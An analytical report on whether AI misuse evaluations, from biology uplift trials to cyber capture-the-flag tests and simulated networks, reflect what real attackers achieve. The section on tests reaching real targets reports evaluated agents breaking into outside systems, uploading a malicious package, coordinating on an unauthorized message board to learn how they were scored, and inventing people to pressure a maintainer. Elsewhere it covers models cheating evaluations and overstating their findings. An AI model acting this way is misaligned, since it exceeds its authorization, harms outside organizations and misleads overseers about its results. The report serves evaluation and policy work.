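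Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It based its judgment of the model's chemical and biological risk mostly on tests with people, according to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The reviewers urged Anthropic to make these tests larger. That seems right, given how much may depend on a few dozen biologists.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. METR's author considers such trials essential but expects them to be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new work than for a known procedure. The evidence so far covers experts on written tasks and novices in the laboratory, and an attacker with a biology degree and access to a laboratory falls between the two.

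### How much did the volunteers resemble attackers?

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Even if all nine participants who completed the core tasks were among the 128 who stayed, they would make up only 7% of that group, so poor attendance can't explain the low success rate.

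Attendance is a weak measure of persistence, though. The rules forbade participants to study the tasks at home, and participants had to stop after eight weeks, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for years. In Scale AI's written tests, most participants earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep working on a hard question.

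Amazon's character profiles may help participants think about what an attacker would want, but they can't make a student willing to risk prison or spend their savings. A real attacker might therefore work harder than the student, or take fewer risks and make slower progress.

The need for secrecy could reduce the uplift from AI as well as the success rate. Active Site's novices sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the trial, and had no reason to hide what they were doing. An attacker who did the same with an ordinary account would leave the AI company a detailed record of the project. To avoid this, an attacker might ask fewer questions, disguise them, or use a weaker model on a private computer. The trial's estimate of what novices gain from AI is therefore most relevant to attackers who are careless about surveillance or have a good model of their own.

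The volunteers may also have been more capable than many lone attackers, in which case their success rates would overstate how often such attackers would succeed. Active Site recruited around Boston, largely among students, and half of the participants were studying a biological subject. In the group without AI, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The trial found no sign that AI helped people with strong reasoning skills more or less than others, but it had too few participants to rule out a difference.

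The biologists in Anthropic's trials are closer in training to an attacker like the one the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. But that suspect was dangerous because he had years of laboratory experience and access to a working laboratory, which a written test doesn't measure.

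## Do cyber evaluations match what real attackers achieve?

Cyberattacks are far more common than biological attacks, so cyber evaluators can check whether models that do well in tests also help people break into real systems. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can read what attackers typed into their models.

Comparing evaluations with real attacks is an incomplete check, because investigators mostly learn about attacks that somebody noticed. Real attacks also have no comparison group. If spies break into a ministry with a model's help, nobody can rerun the attack to see whether they would have succeeded without it. Documented cases show what attackers achieved with AI, but researchers can't use them to measure uplift directly.

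### What the tests measure

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a single program or website and retrieve hidden text (the flag). In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that, in a later comparison, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

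Every capture-the-flag challenge has a solution, and the flag proves that the model has found it, but a real attacker may spend weeks on a system with no useful flaw. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) adds that a model may remember the solution from its training data or find it online. Evaluators can prevent the search by cutting off internet access, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers are online.

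Real attacks also involve many linked steps, so AISI builds simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also finished it in 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In later tests, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

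Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar success rates. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Some evaluators use real software instead. The security company Irregular tests models on challenges built from real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reported, including one based on the Firefox browser. By September OpenAI had classed Astra as having "Critical" cyber capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

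An attacker would value a model that can find previously unknown flaws, but would still need a worthwhile target that runs the software and hasn't fixed the flaw, and a way to get from the flaw to money or secrets. AISI came closer to a realistic setting when it spent two weeks having models look for security mistakes in a test copy of its own cloud platform. The models found several real mistakes, but the people directing them worked for AISI and had its permission.

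A model can also get a high score by cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the flag through a mistake in the test's design may receive credit for an attack it could not carry out elsewhere.

### Defenders, secrecy and the choice of target

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI plans to add active defenses and says it can't tell from its current results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

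A small chance of detection at each step could greatly reduce how often an attack succeeds. Suppose a model finishes a 32-step attack 60% of the time without monitoring, and that with monitoring, each step has an independent chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack.

| Chance of an alarm at each step | Chance of finishing the attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

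AISI's results don't indicate which row is closest to the truth, because the models had no reason to avoid setting off alarms. A model that knew alarms mattered might choose stealthier methods and do better than its behavior in the simulation suggests.

Tests also assign the model a target, whereas many criminals will take any victim they can get. If an attack works against 2% of targets, a gang that tries 500 can expect about ten successes, but a spy who needs one particular ministry's files has a 2% chance. The same test result can therefore indicate a serious threat from one kind of attacker and a fairly small one from another.

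### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

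Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a system to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The attackers also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Unlike a test, a real network has no flag that would immediately confirm success.

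Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares some of them with the 2025 campaign.

| Attackers | Targets | Known break-ins | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | About 30 organizations | "A handful" | Chose targets, approved key steps, checked results |
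| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations | At least 8 organizations lost email | Directed the operation and refined the AI's instructions |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | About 50 organizations | At least 3 | Developed tools and took part in some break-ins |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Parties, media and think tanks; no total given | At least 4 websites | Chose targets, built tools with AI and directed its agents |
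| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days | No total given | Set the scope of each attack |

The criminals in the last row had already stolen credentials from one AI company. Their main goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. An evaluator who counted stolen credentials as success would rate this group much higher than one who counted only access to the model.

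The Russian spies could get around some of the defenses that AISI's simulations leave out. Their AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malicious software, and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. But the group did not evade every defender, as Anthropic eventually caught it.

Dividing known break-ins by targets gives about 15% for the 2025 campaign, if "a handful" means four or five, and 6% for the group with the students. These figures are unreliable as success rates because some targets may have faced only a preliminary scan, Anthropic cut the operations short, and it may have missed some break-ins.

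A real-world success rate of 15%, even if accurate, would be consistent with a score of 60% on a simulated network. If attackers get into a quarter of the networks they try, and then complete 60% of those attacks, they succeed against 15% of their targets.

The attackers and the evaluators also used different models. Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity with its more capable Fable or Mythos models. These cases therefore can't confirm or refute the test results for Mythos. At most, the cases show what attackers did with weaker models, which they could use more freely.

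Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks: 67% used it to develop malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network. AISI's simulations start inside the network, so they largely test a part of the attack for which few of these people used AI.

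That may be changing. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Their score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, so a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded.

The cases suggest uplift most strongly where the attackers had few resources. A state intelligence service could have broken into many of the same organizations without AI. A single hacktivist seems less likely to have managed such a broad campaign without it, although Anthropic had no similar hacktivist working without AI for comparison.

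### The case that tests exaggerate the danger

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's ability to do something harmful is only part of the risk. They say evaluators also need to estimate how often attackers would use that ability and how much damage they would do with it.

In their view, attackers will adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

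Studies had shown that AI could cheaply write convincing phishing emails, the deceptive messages criminals send to steal money or passwords. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organization's count fell sharply after a provider of free web addresses closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited the criminals.

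The tests may even have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails, because anyone who replies is likely to be gullible enough to pay. An evaluator who rewards convincing prose would be testing for a quality these scammers avoid.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions that a hacker might ask an AI assistant, phrased them neutrally, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and between 33% and 55% of their answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nonetheless judged the risk to be only moderate, because such help made known techniques somewhat faster but didn't let complete novices carry out whole attacks, nor did it greatly increase the number of targets.

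The same test also revealed the opposite error. The three models complied with only 8% to 34% of blunt requests from an older set of cyber questions. A proxy adversary who announces a criminal purpose will make a model's refusals look much more effective than they would be against a tactful attacker.

The "moderate" rating applied to question-and-answer help from models that are now old. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that the risk would rise if AI could automate later parts of an attack, letting attackers reach more victims. The 2025 espionage campaign did both within months. Their factors are still useful, but applying them today would probably produce a higher estimate of the risk.

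They also considered the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should track many of them as an early warning. They replied that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. Both points are reasonable. An automated test that takes little effort to run can cover abilities that nobody uses yet, while a labor-intensive trial should probably concentrate on what attackers would want.

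### Many more flaws, few of them exploited

A more recent argument that tests exaggerate the danger is based on figures for software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 flaws published in 2026 by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, whose own count had passed 100,000, attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI, but says the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

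VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had exploited only 14. According to The Next Web, Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

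The supply of known flaws doubled, but attackers apparently did not exploit many more of them. This suggests that a shortage of known flaws had not been holding them back. A test in which a model finds dozens of flaws may therefore be little help in predicting how many attacks will follow.

Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit rises with the total. At 1.4%, they would exploit 700 out of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 out of 100,000. Researchers at Cisco Talos, another security group, found a smaller increase than a steady share would produce. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the U.S. government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by a third, but defenders still had more exploited flaws to deal with.

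The share of published flaws that are exploited can also fall for reasons unrelated to attackers. More organizations can now register flaws, which increases the number published without affecting the number exploited. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, deliberately does not divide one by the other.

The figure of 14 out of 1,061 is especially weak evidence about attackers' use of AI, because it covers only flaws that became public and whose discovery somebody credited to AI. Attackers who find a flaw have a strong reason to keep it secret. The Chinese-speaking group with the two students used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security equipment, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group kept its working attacks in a private collection.

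A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks. Criminals may use one flaw against thousands of companies, or break in without exploiting any flaw. Anthropic found that one network of extortionists began most of its break-ins with stolen passwords or other credentials. AI could make such a group much more productive without adding to VulnCheck's count.

### Undetected attacks and slow adoption

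VulnCheck's own work shows how easily an exploited flaw can go uncounted. In November 2026, it set up decoy copies of the medical records program OpenEMR in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, but on December 4 the U.S. government's list of exploited flaws still contained none from OpenEMR. Without decoys, VulnCheck might have missed these attacks too.

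Threat reports from AI companies have a similar blind spot, because a company can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. An attacker who used one of those models for privacy would not appear in Anthropic's data.

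The delay in access also helps explain why attackers may not yet have done what the newest models can do in tests. VulnCheck's detailed figures end in June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had not released that model to the general public. Criminals also need time to adopt new tools, and may see no reason to hurry while their old methods still make money.

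Some evidence suggests that attacks are getting faster. Joos's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. However, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

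Slow adoption could plausibly explain why real attacks lag behind test results, but not indefinitely. If models with public weights match Mythos Preview and successful attacks still don't increase within a year or so, there will be a much stronger case that the tests exaggerate the danger. Undetected attacks are also unlikely to explain the gap for long, because victims may overlook stolen files but usually notice ransom demands.

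### When the tests reached real targets

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

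In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. It later raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", partly because incidents like these had made it less certain.

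The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July worked on a larger scale. METR's investigation (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

These break-ins weaken the argument that cyber tests exaggerate danger because their targets are artificial. The outside systems belonged to real organizations, and nobody had designed them to be solvable. The models got in even though no one had asked them to attack those organizations. Someone who directed the same models at similar systems could presumably do at least as well.

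That claim is about ability, and the incidents support it well. They are poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because companies disclose the break-ins but not how many real systems their models tried and failed to enter. A model that breaks into one poorly secured network may fail against a hundred others.

AISI published more figures on a similar incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

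The most serious attempts failed. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI's simulated networks have no human maintainers, so they could not have measured this obstacle. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

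The agents also had advantages that an attacker with an ordinary account would lack. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It has since restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

The agents also had a different goal from a criminal's. They were trying to complete a test, so they did not need to collect a ransom, hide or sell stolen data, or avoid arrest. A criminal has to manage all of this, usually against a target chosen for its value. But a criminal can supply what the agents lacked, such as a list of promising victims, stolen passwords and the judgment to abandon an attack that is making no progress.

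## How can evaluators allow for a proxy that falls short?

Evaluators often have to use a proxy who has less skill, time or money than the attacker. They can compensate by helping the proxy during the test, or by assuming afterward that the attacker would do better.

In draft guidelines, NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor, and to compensate for any remaining gap. If attackers could put more effort into the model than the evaluators did, developers should allow for that when they interpret the results.

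The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is firmer, at least for AI developers that sign it. Appendix 3 requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and at least matches what the relevant misuse actors could manage. Evaluators must also have enough computing power, staff and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, each developer determines who the relevant misuse actors are by writing its own attack scenarios, so a developer that considers only unskilled attackers has very little to match.

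### Helping the proxy

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests compensating for a red team that is weaker than the attacker by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. Dividing the task works like the leg-ups in bank tests. A red team with four weeks can't attempt a yearlong project, but it can start each stage from a correct version of the previous one.

The results for the separate stages also put an upper bound on how often people could complete the whole attack. If every step is necessary, that rate can't be higher than their success rate on the hardest step from a perfect start. Suppose volunteers complete four steps 80%, 60%, 5% and 70% of the time. People like them would complete the whole attack at most 5% of the time, even if the same few people tend to succeed at every step. If success at each step is independent, the figure is about 1.7%.

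This bound no longer holds if an attacker can avoid the hardest step, perhaps by buying something the volunteers had to make. It also assumes that attackers get no more tries than the volunteers.

Extra access can also make up for a red team having less time than an attacker, because a team with a version of the model that never refuses doesn't have to work around refusals. Evaluators could measure the time saved by giving this version to half the team. If a task takes three days with it and 12 days without it, 20 business days with it are equivalent to about 80 with the ordinary version. That is 16 weeks, still far less than the year an attacker might have. The ratio might also be smaller on a harder task, where refusals may not be the main obstacle.

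Developers can easily give a red team inside information, since they already have it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that red teams know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and that developers state anything the team doesn't know about the safeguards. A team that knows how a filter works may concentrate on beating it and overlook a route that an outsider would try, so a developer might also want a team that starts with no inside knowledge.

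A red team that succeeds only with all this help hasn't shown that a real attacker would succeed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends finding the minimum access the team needs to reach its goal. It makes sense to start with the most help. If the team fails then, the evaluators can skip the versions with less help. If it succeeds, they can withdraw one advantage at a time until it fails.

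### Testing several levels of skill

The same ability may be useful to different attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that finds software flaws, which a criminal organization and a state might use in different ways. Uplift can also be greatest for people with intermediate skills, so evaluators who test only novices and experts may miss it.

Each added group of participants makes a trial more expensive or less sensitive. A trial with 150 people, half of them using the model, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 41%. If the organizers instead ran separate trials with 50 novices, 50 amateurs and 50 experts, the rate in each trial would have to rise from 20% to about 58% for the same chance of detection.

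Evaluators could instead recruit people with a wide range of experience and fit a curve relating skill to success. Every participant would then contribute to the estimate for every level of skill. This works only if success changes fairly smoothly with skill and evaluators can measure the right skill. Years of study, for example, may reveal little about how well someone handles a pipette. The curve is also a guess beyond the most skilled participant, so it can't replace a test for a state program.

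### An attacker with a million dollars

Evaluators can vary a proxy's budget more easily than its skill when an AI agent carries out most of the attack. Suppose they have an agent attack a simulated company and treat a 40% success rate per attempt as dangerous. The agent succeeds 10% of the time with $100 of computing per attempt, 18% with $1,000 and 26% with $10,000. The evaluators can't afford to spend more, and their best result is well below 40%.

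Each tenfold increase in the budget raised the agent's success rate by eight percentage points. If that continues, the rate will be 34% at $100,000 and 42% at $1 million. It will cross the danger line at about $560,000, so the model would be dangerous in the hands of an attacker with $1 million, even though no test showed this.

The conclusion changes if the curve flattens. Suppose each further tenfold increase in budget adds half as many percentage points as the one before (four, then two, then one). The attacker with $1 million would then succeed 32% of the time, and no budget would raise the success rate above 34%.

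The curve could also steepen. Success rates often follow an S-shaped curve, and one that fits the three results to within about one point predicts a much worse outcome.

| Budget per attempt | Steady gains | Flattening gains | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $1,000 | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| $10,000 | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| $100,000 | 34% | 30% | 39% |
| $1 million | 42% | 32% | 54% |

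The three results can't show which curve is right. Evaluators also can't safely assume that the curve has the same shape as an earlier model's, because in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, older models stopped improving as budgets grew while newer ones generally kept improving.

Chance makes the forecast even less certain. If the evaluators made 100 attempts at each budget, the steady-gains forecast for $1 million would have a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 59%. Those 300 attempts would cost $1.11 million. Testing at $100,000 per attempt would help, but the evaluators would need about 1,000 attempts, costing about $100 million, to reliably distinguish 34% from 30%.

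The attacker might not spend the whole million on one attempt. If each $10,000 attempt has a 26% chance of success, two independent attempts have a 45% chance of at least one success, which is already above 40%. But repeated attempts may not be independent. If the agent always breaks into 26% of networks and never into the others, trying the same network again achieves nothing. Evaluators should therefore repeat attempts on the same target, and specify whether the danger line applies to one attempt or to everything an attacker can afford. A danger line for one attempt makes sense mainly when attackers get only one try, for example because a failure would alert the defenders.

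Even with these problems, extrapolating is better than treating 26% as the success rate for every attacker. If the evaluators publish all three results, readers can at least see that success was still rising when the money ran out.

### How large should the safety margin be?

In the example, the best measured result is 14 points below the danger line. The attacker with $1 million would add 6 points if the gains flatten, 16 if they stay steady and 28 if they follow the S-shaped curve. The safety margin is therefore enough only if the gains flatten.

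The European Commission's code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be. The margin must allow for possible improvements in the model's abilities after the test, elicitation that fell short, and safeguards that attackers might get around. Developers must explain their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

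*Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example policy for a hypothetical developer, similarly bases safety margins on the level of uncertainty. That is sensible, but two people who agree on the principle could still choose margins as different as 5 and 25 points.

The main objection to safety margins is that developers choose them by judgment and have a commercial interest in choosing small ones. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. These decisions affect how safe a model is, yet developers don't have to disclose them as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

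Developers could make their margins easier to check by choosing them before seeing the results. They could also report the largest margin that would leave the decision unchanged. In the example, the developer would report that the model passes with any margin up to 14 points. A reader who thinks 20 points would be prudent could then see that the model fails by that standard.

Past errors can also replace some of the judgment. The EU code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration. A developer could compare each old test result with the best result that anyone later got from the same model, and set the new margin at the largest error so far. If the errors show no trend, the chance that the next one will be larger than all n earlier ones is

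1 ÷ (n + 1)

With four past evaluations, that chance is 20%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 evaluations, or nearly ten years at two a year, unless developers pool their records. A trend in the errors is also quite likely, since newer models can use larger budgets. Even so, a margin based on four real errors is easier to defend than one based on none.

### Testing again before the margin runs out

Attackers' methods improve after a test, so the margin shrinks over time. Suppose better tools add two percentage points a month to the success rate in the example. If the developer retests every six months and needs another month to strengthen its safeguards, attackers can gain 14 points before the developer responds. That uses up the entire margin, leaving none to cover an attacker with a larger budget. The developer can keep a larger margin, test more often or respond faster.

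The EU code requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model's capabilities haven't changed or if the developer will put a more capable model on the market within a month. Developers also have to update the report if they have reason to think that new developments, including much better evaluation methods, have undermined their earlier conclusion. If someone else publishes a new scaffold, a developer could therefore have to reassess a model that hasn't changed.

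Between full assessments, developers must run quicker tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of training. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, which reproduces the code's safety chapter, shows that these tests don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. They may therefore use weaker elicitation than the original test. If a model succeeds in a quick test, that is a good reason to run a full assessment, but a failure may only mean that the elicitation was weak.

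### Comparing predictions with real misuse

Evaluators can also check whether their proxies are realistic by looking at what people do with released models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends comparing test results with real-world observations of similar models, and recording how past risk predictions compare with the models' actual impact. If evaluators predicted that novices would get stuck writing malware, but the developer later finds novices using its model to finish writing it, the proxies were probably too weak.

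The EU code requires monitoring after release, and its suggested methods include watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. In July 2026, the AI Office and companies that had signed the code discussed how data on real use can complement tests done before release, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

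Checking predictions against actual attacks works much better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will cause 0.05 biological attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If the prediction is right, there is a 95% chance of no attack in a given year. If the true rate is ten times as high, there is still a 61% chance. A year without an attack therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by only about 1.6.

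Developers can learn more by looking at earlier stages, for example by tracking how often people ask for help with a dangerous step and where they give up. But the people a developer catches may be less skilled than those it misses. If so, a developer that modeled its proxies only on the people it caught would underestimate the danger.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison. If a developer predicts serious misuse, blocks the relevant requests and then sees little misuse, the prediction may still have been right. To find out, the developer would have to look at blocked attempts or at similar models with weaker safeguards.

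### Putting the argument in writing

GovAI, a research organization that commented on NIST's guidelines, recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, or structured safety argument, before release. A safety case is called an inability case when the argument is that the model can't do enough harm even without safeguards.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how a developer might make this argument about cyberattacks. The main claim is that the model's abilities don't pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer identifies ways the model could contribute to an attack, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies the test conditions, and connects the results to the main claim through a series of smaller claims.

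Each remedy for a weak proxy can support one of these smaller claims. For the simulated company, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No likely attacker will spend more than $1 million | A written description of the attackers | A richer attacker |
| The test is no harder than the real attack | Easier tasks, divided into steps | An easier route to the same harm |
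| Attackers can't use the model better than the evaluators did | Extra access and information for the red team | A better scaffold |
| Success stays below 40% at $1 million | Tests at rising budgets, plus a safety margin | A curve that doesn't flatten |
| All this will hold until the next test | Regular retesting and monitoring | A sudden advance in methods |

If each claim in the table has an independent 90% chance of being true, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. At 99% each, the chance is 95%. One false claim doesn't necessarily make the model dangerous, because another may have a margin of safety that makes up for it. If real attackers have only $10,000, for example, the evaluators can be wrong about the curve above that amount.

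Writing the argument down makes a missing row easier to spot. Without the first claim, a reader might see the 26% result and never ask how much money the attackers have. But writing it down doesn't produce new evidence, and a developer can still fill in every row with optimistic guesses.

Inability cases are becoming harder to make for the most capable models. OpenAI could not make one for Astra because it had already concluded that it couldn't rule out the model being capable of critical cyberattacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* instead starts from a model that could be dangerous and argues that safeguards make misuse take too much effort. A red team measures how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer uses that measurement to estimate how much misuse the safeguards will prevent, and keeps updating the estimate after release.

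If a proxy red team needs 100 hours to get past the safeguards and a skilled attacker needs 10, the developer will overestimate how many attackers give up. Evaluators can use the same remedies here, but to correct an estimate of effort instead of a success rate.

### What the EU has enforced so far

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in another way.

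The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law on August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that it can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission was interested in how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of released models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These requests are a preliminary step that may lead to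 a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) was still covering the Commission's questions to the two companies. The case is about containing models during tests, and the Commission does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether any developer's proxies were strong enough.

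This would take skilled staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for the AI safety unit to grow to 100.

A small team can still find some weaknesses without repeating a test. Developers who sign the code must tell the AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities and what resources their evaluators had. They must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If refusals had spoiled 30% of the runs, five samples would have an 83% chance of including at least one spoiled run. Five samples are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the AI Office can ask for more.

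### Trials that take longer than a release

Most of these remedies take time, which developers often lack. The researcher who wrote about the Active Site trial for METR says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. The EU's suggested 20 business days is at the long end of that range. In the Active Site trial, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

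According to the researcher, the scarcest resource is people who can run a large trial well. Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the researcher gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for AI models, but well above the estimated $0.4 million for a virology test. Developers can reuse a written test on every new model, but it stops being informative once models beat the experts, often within months.

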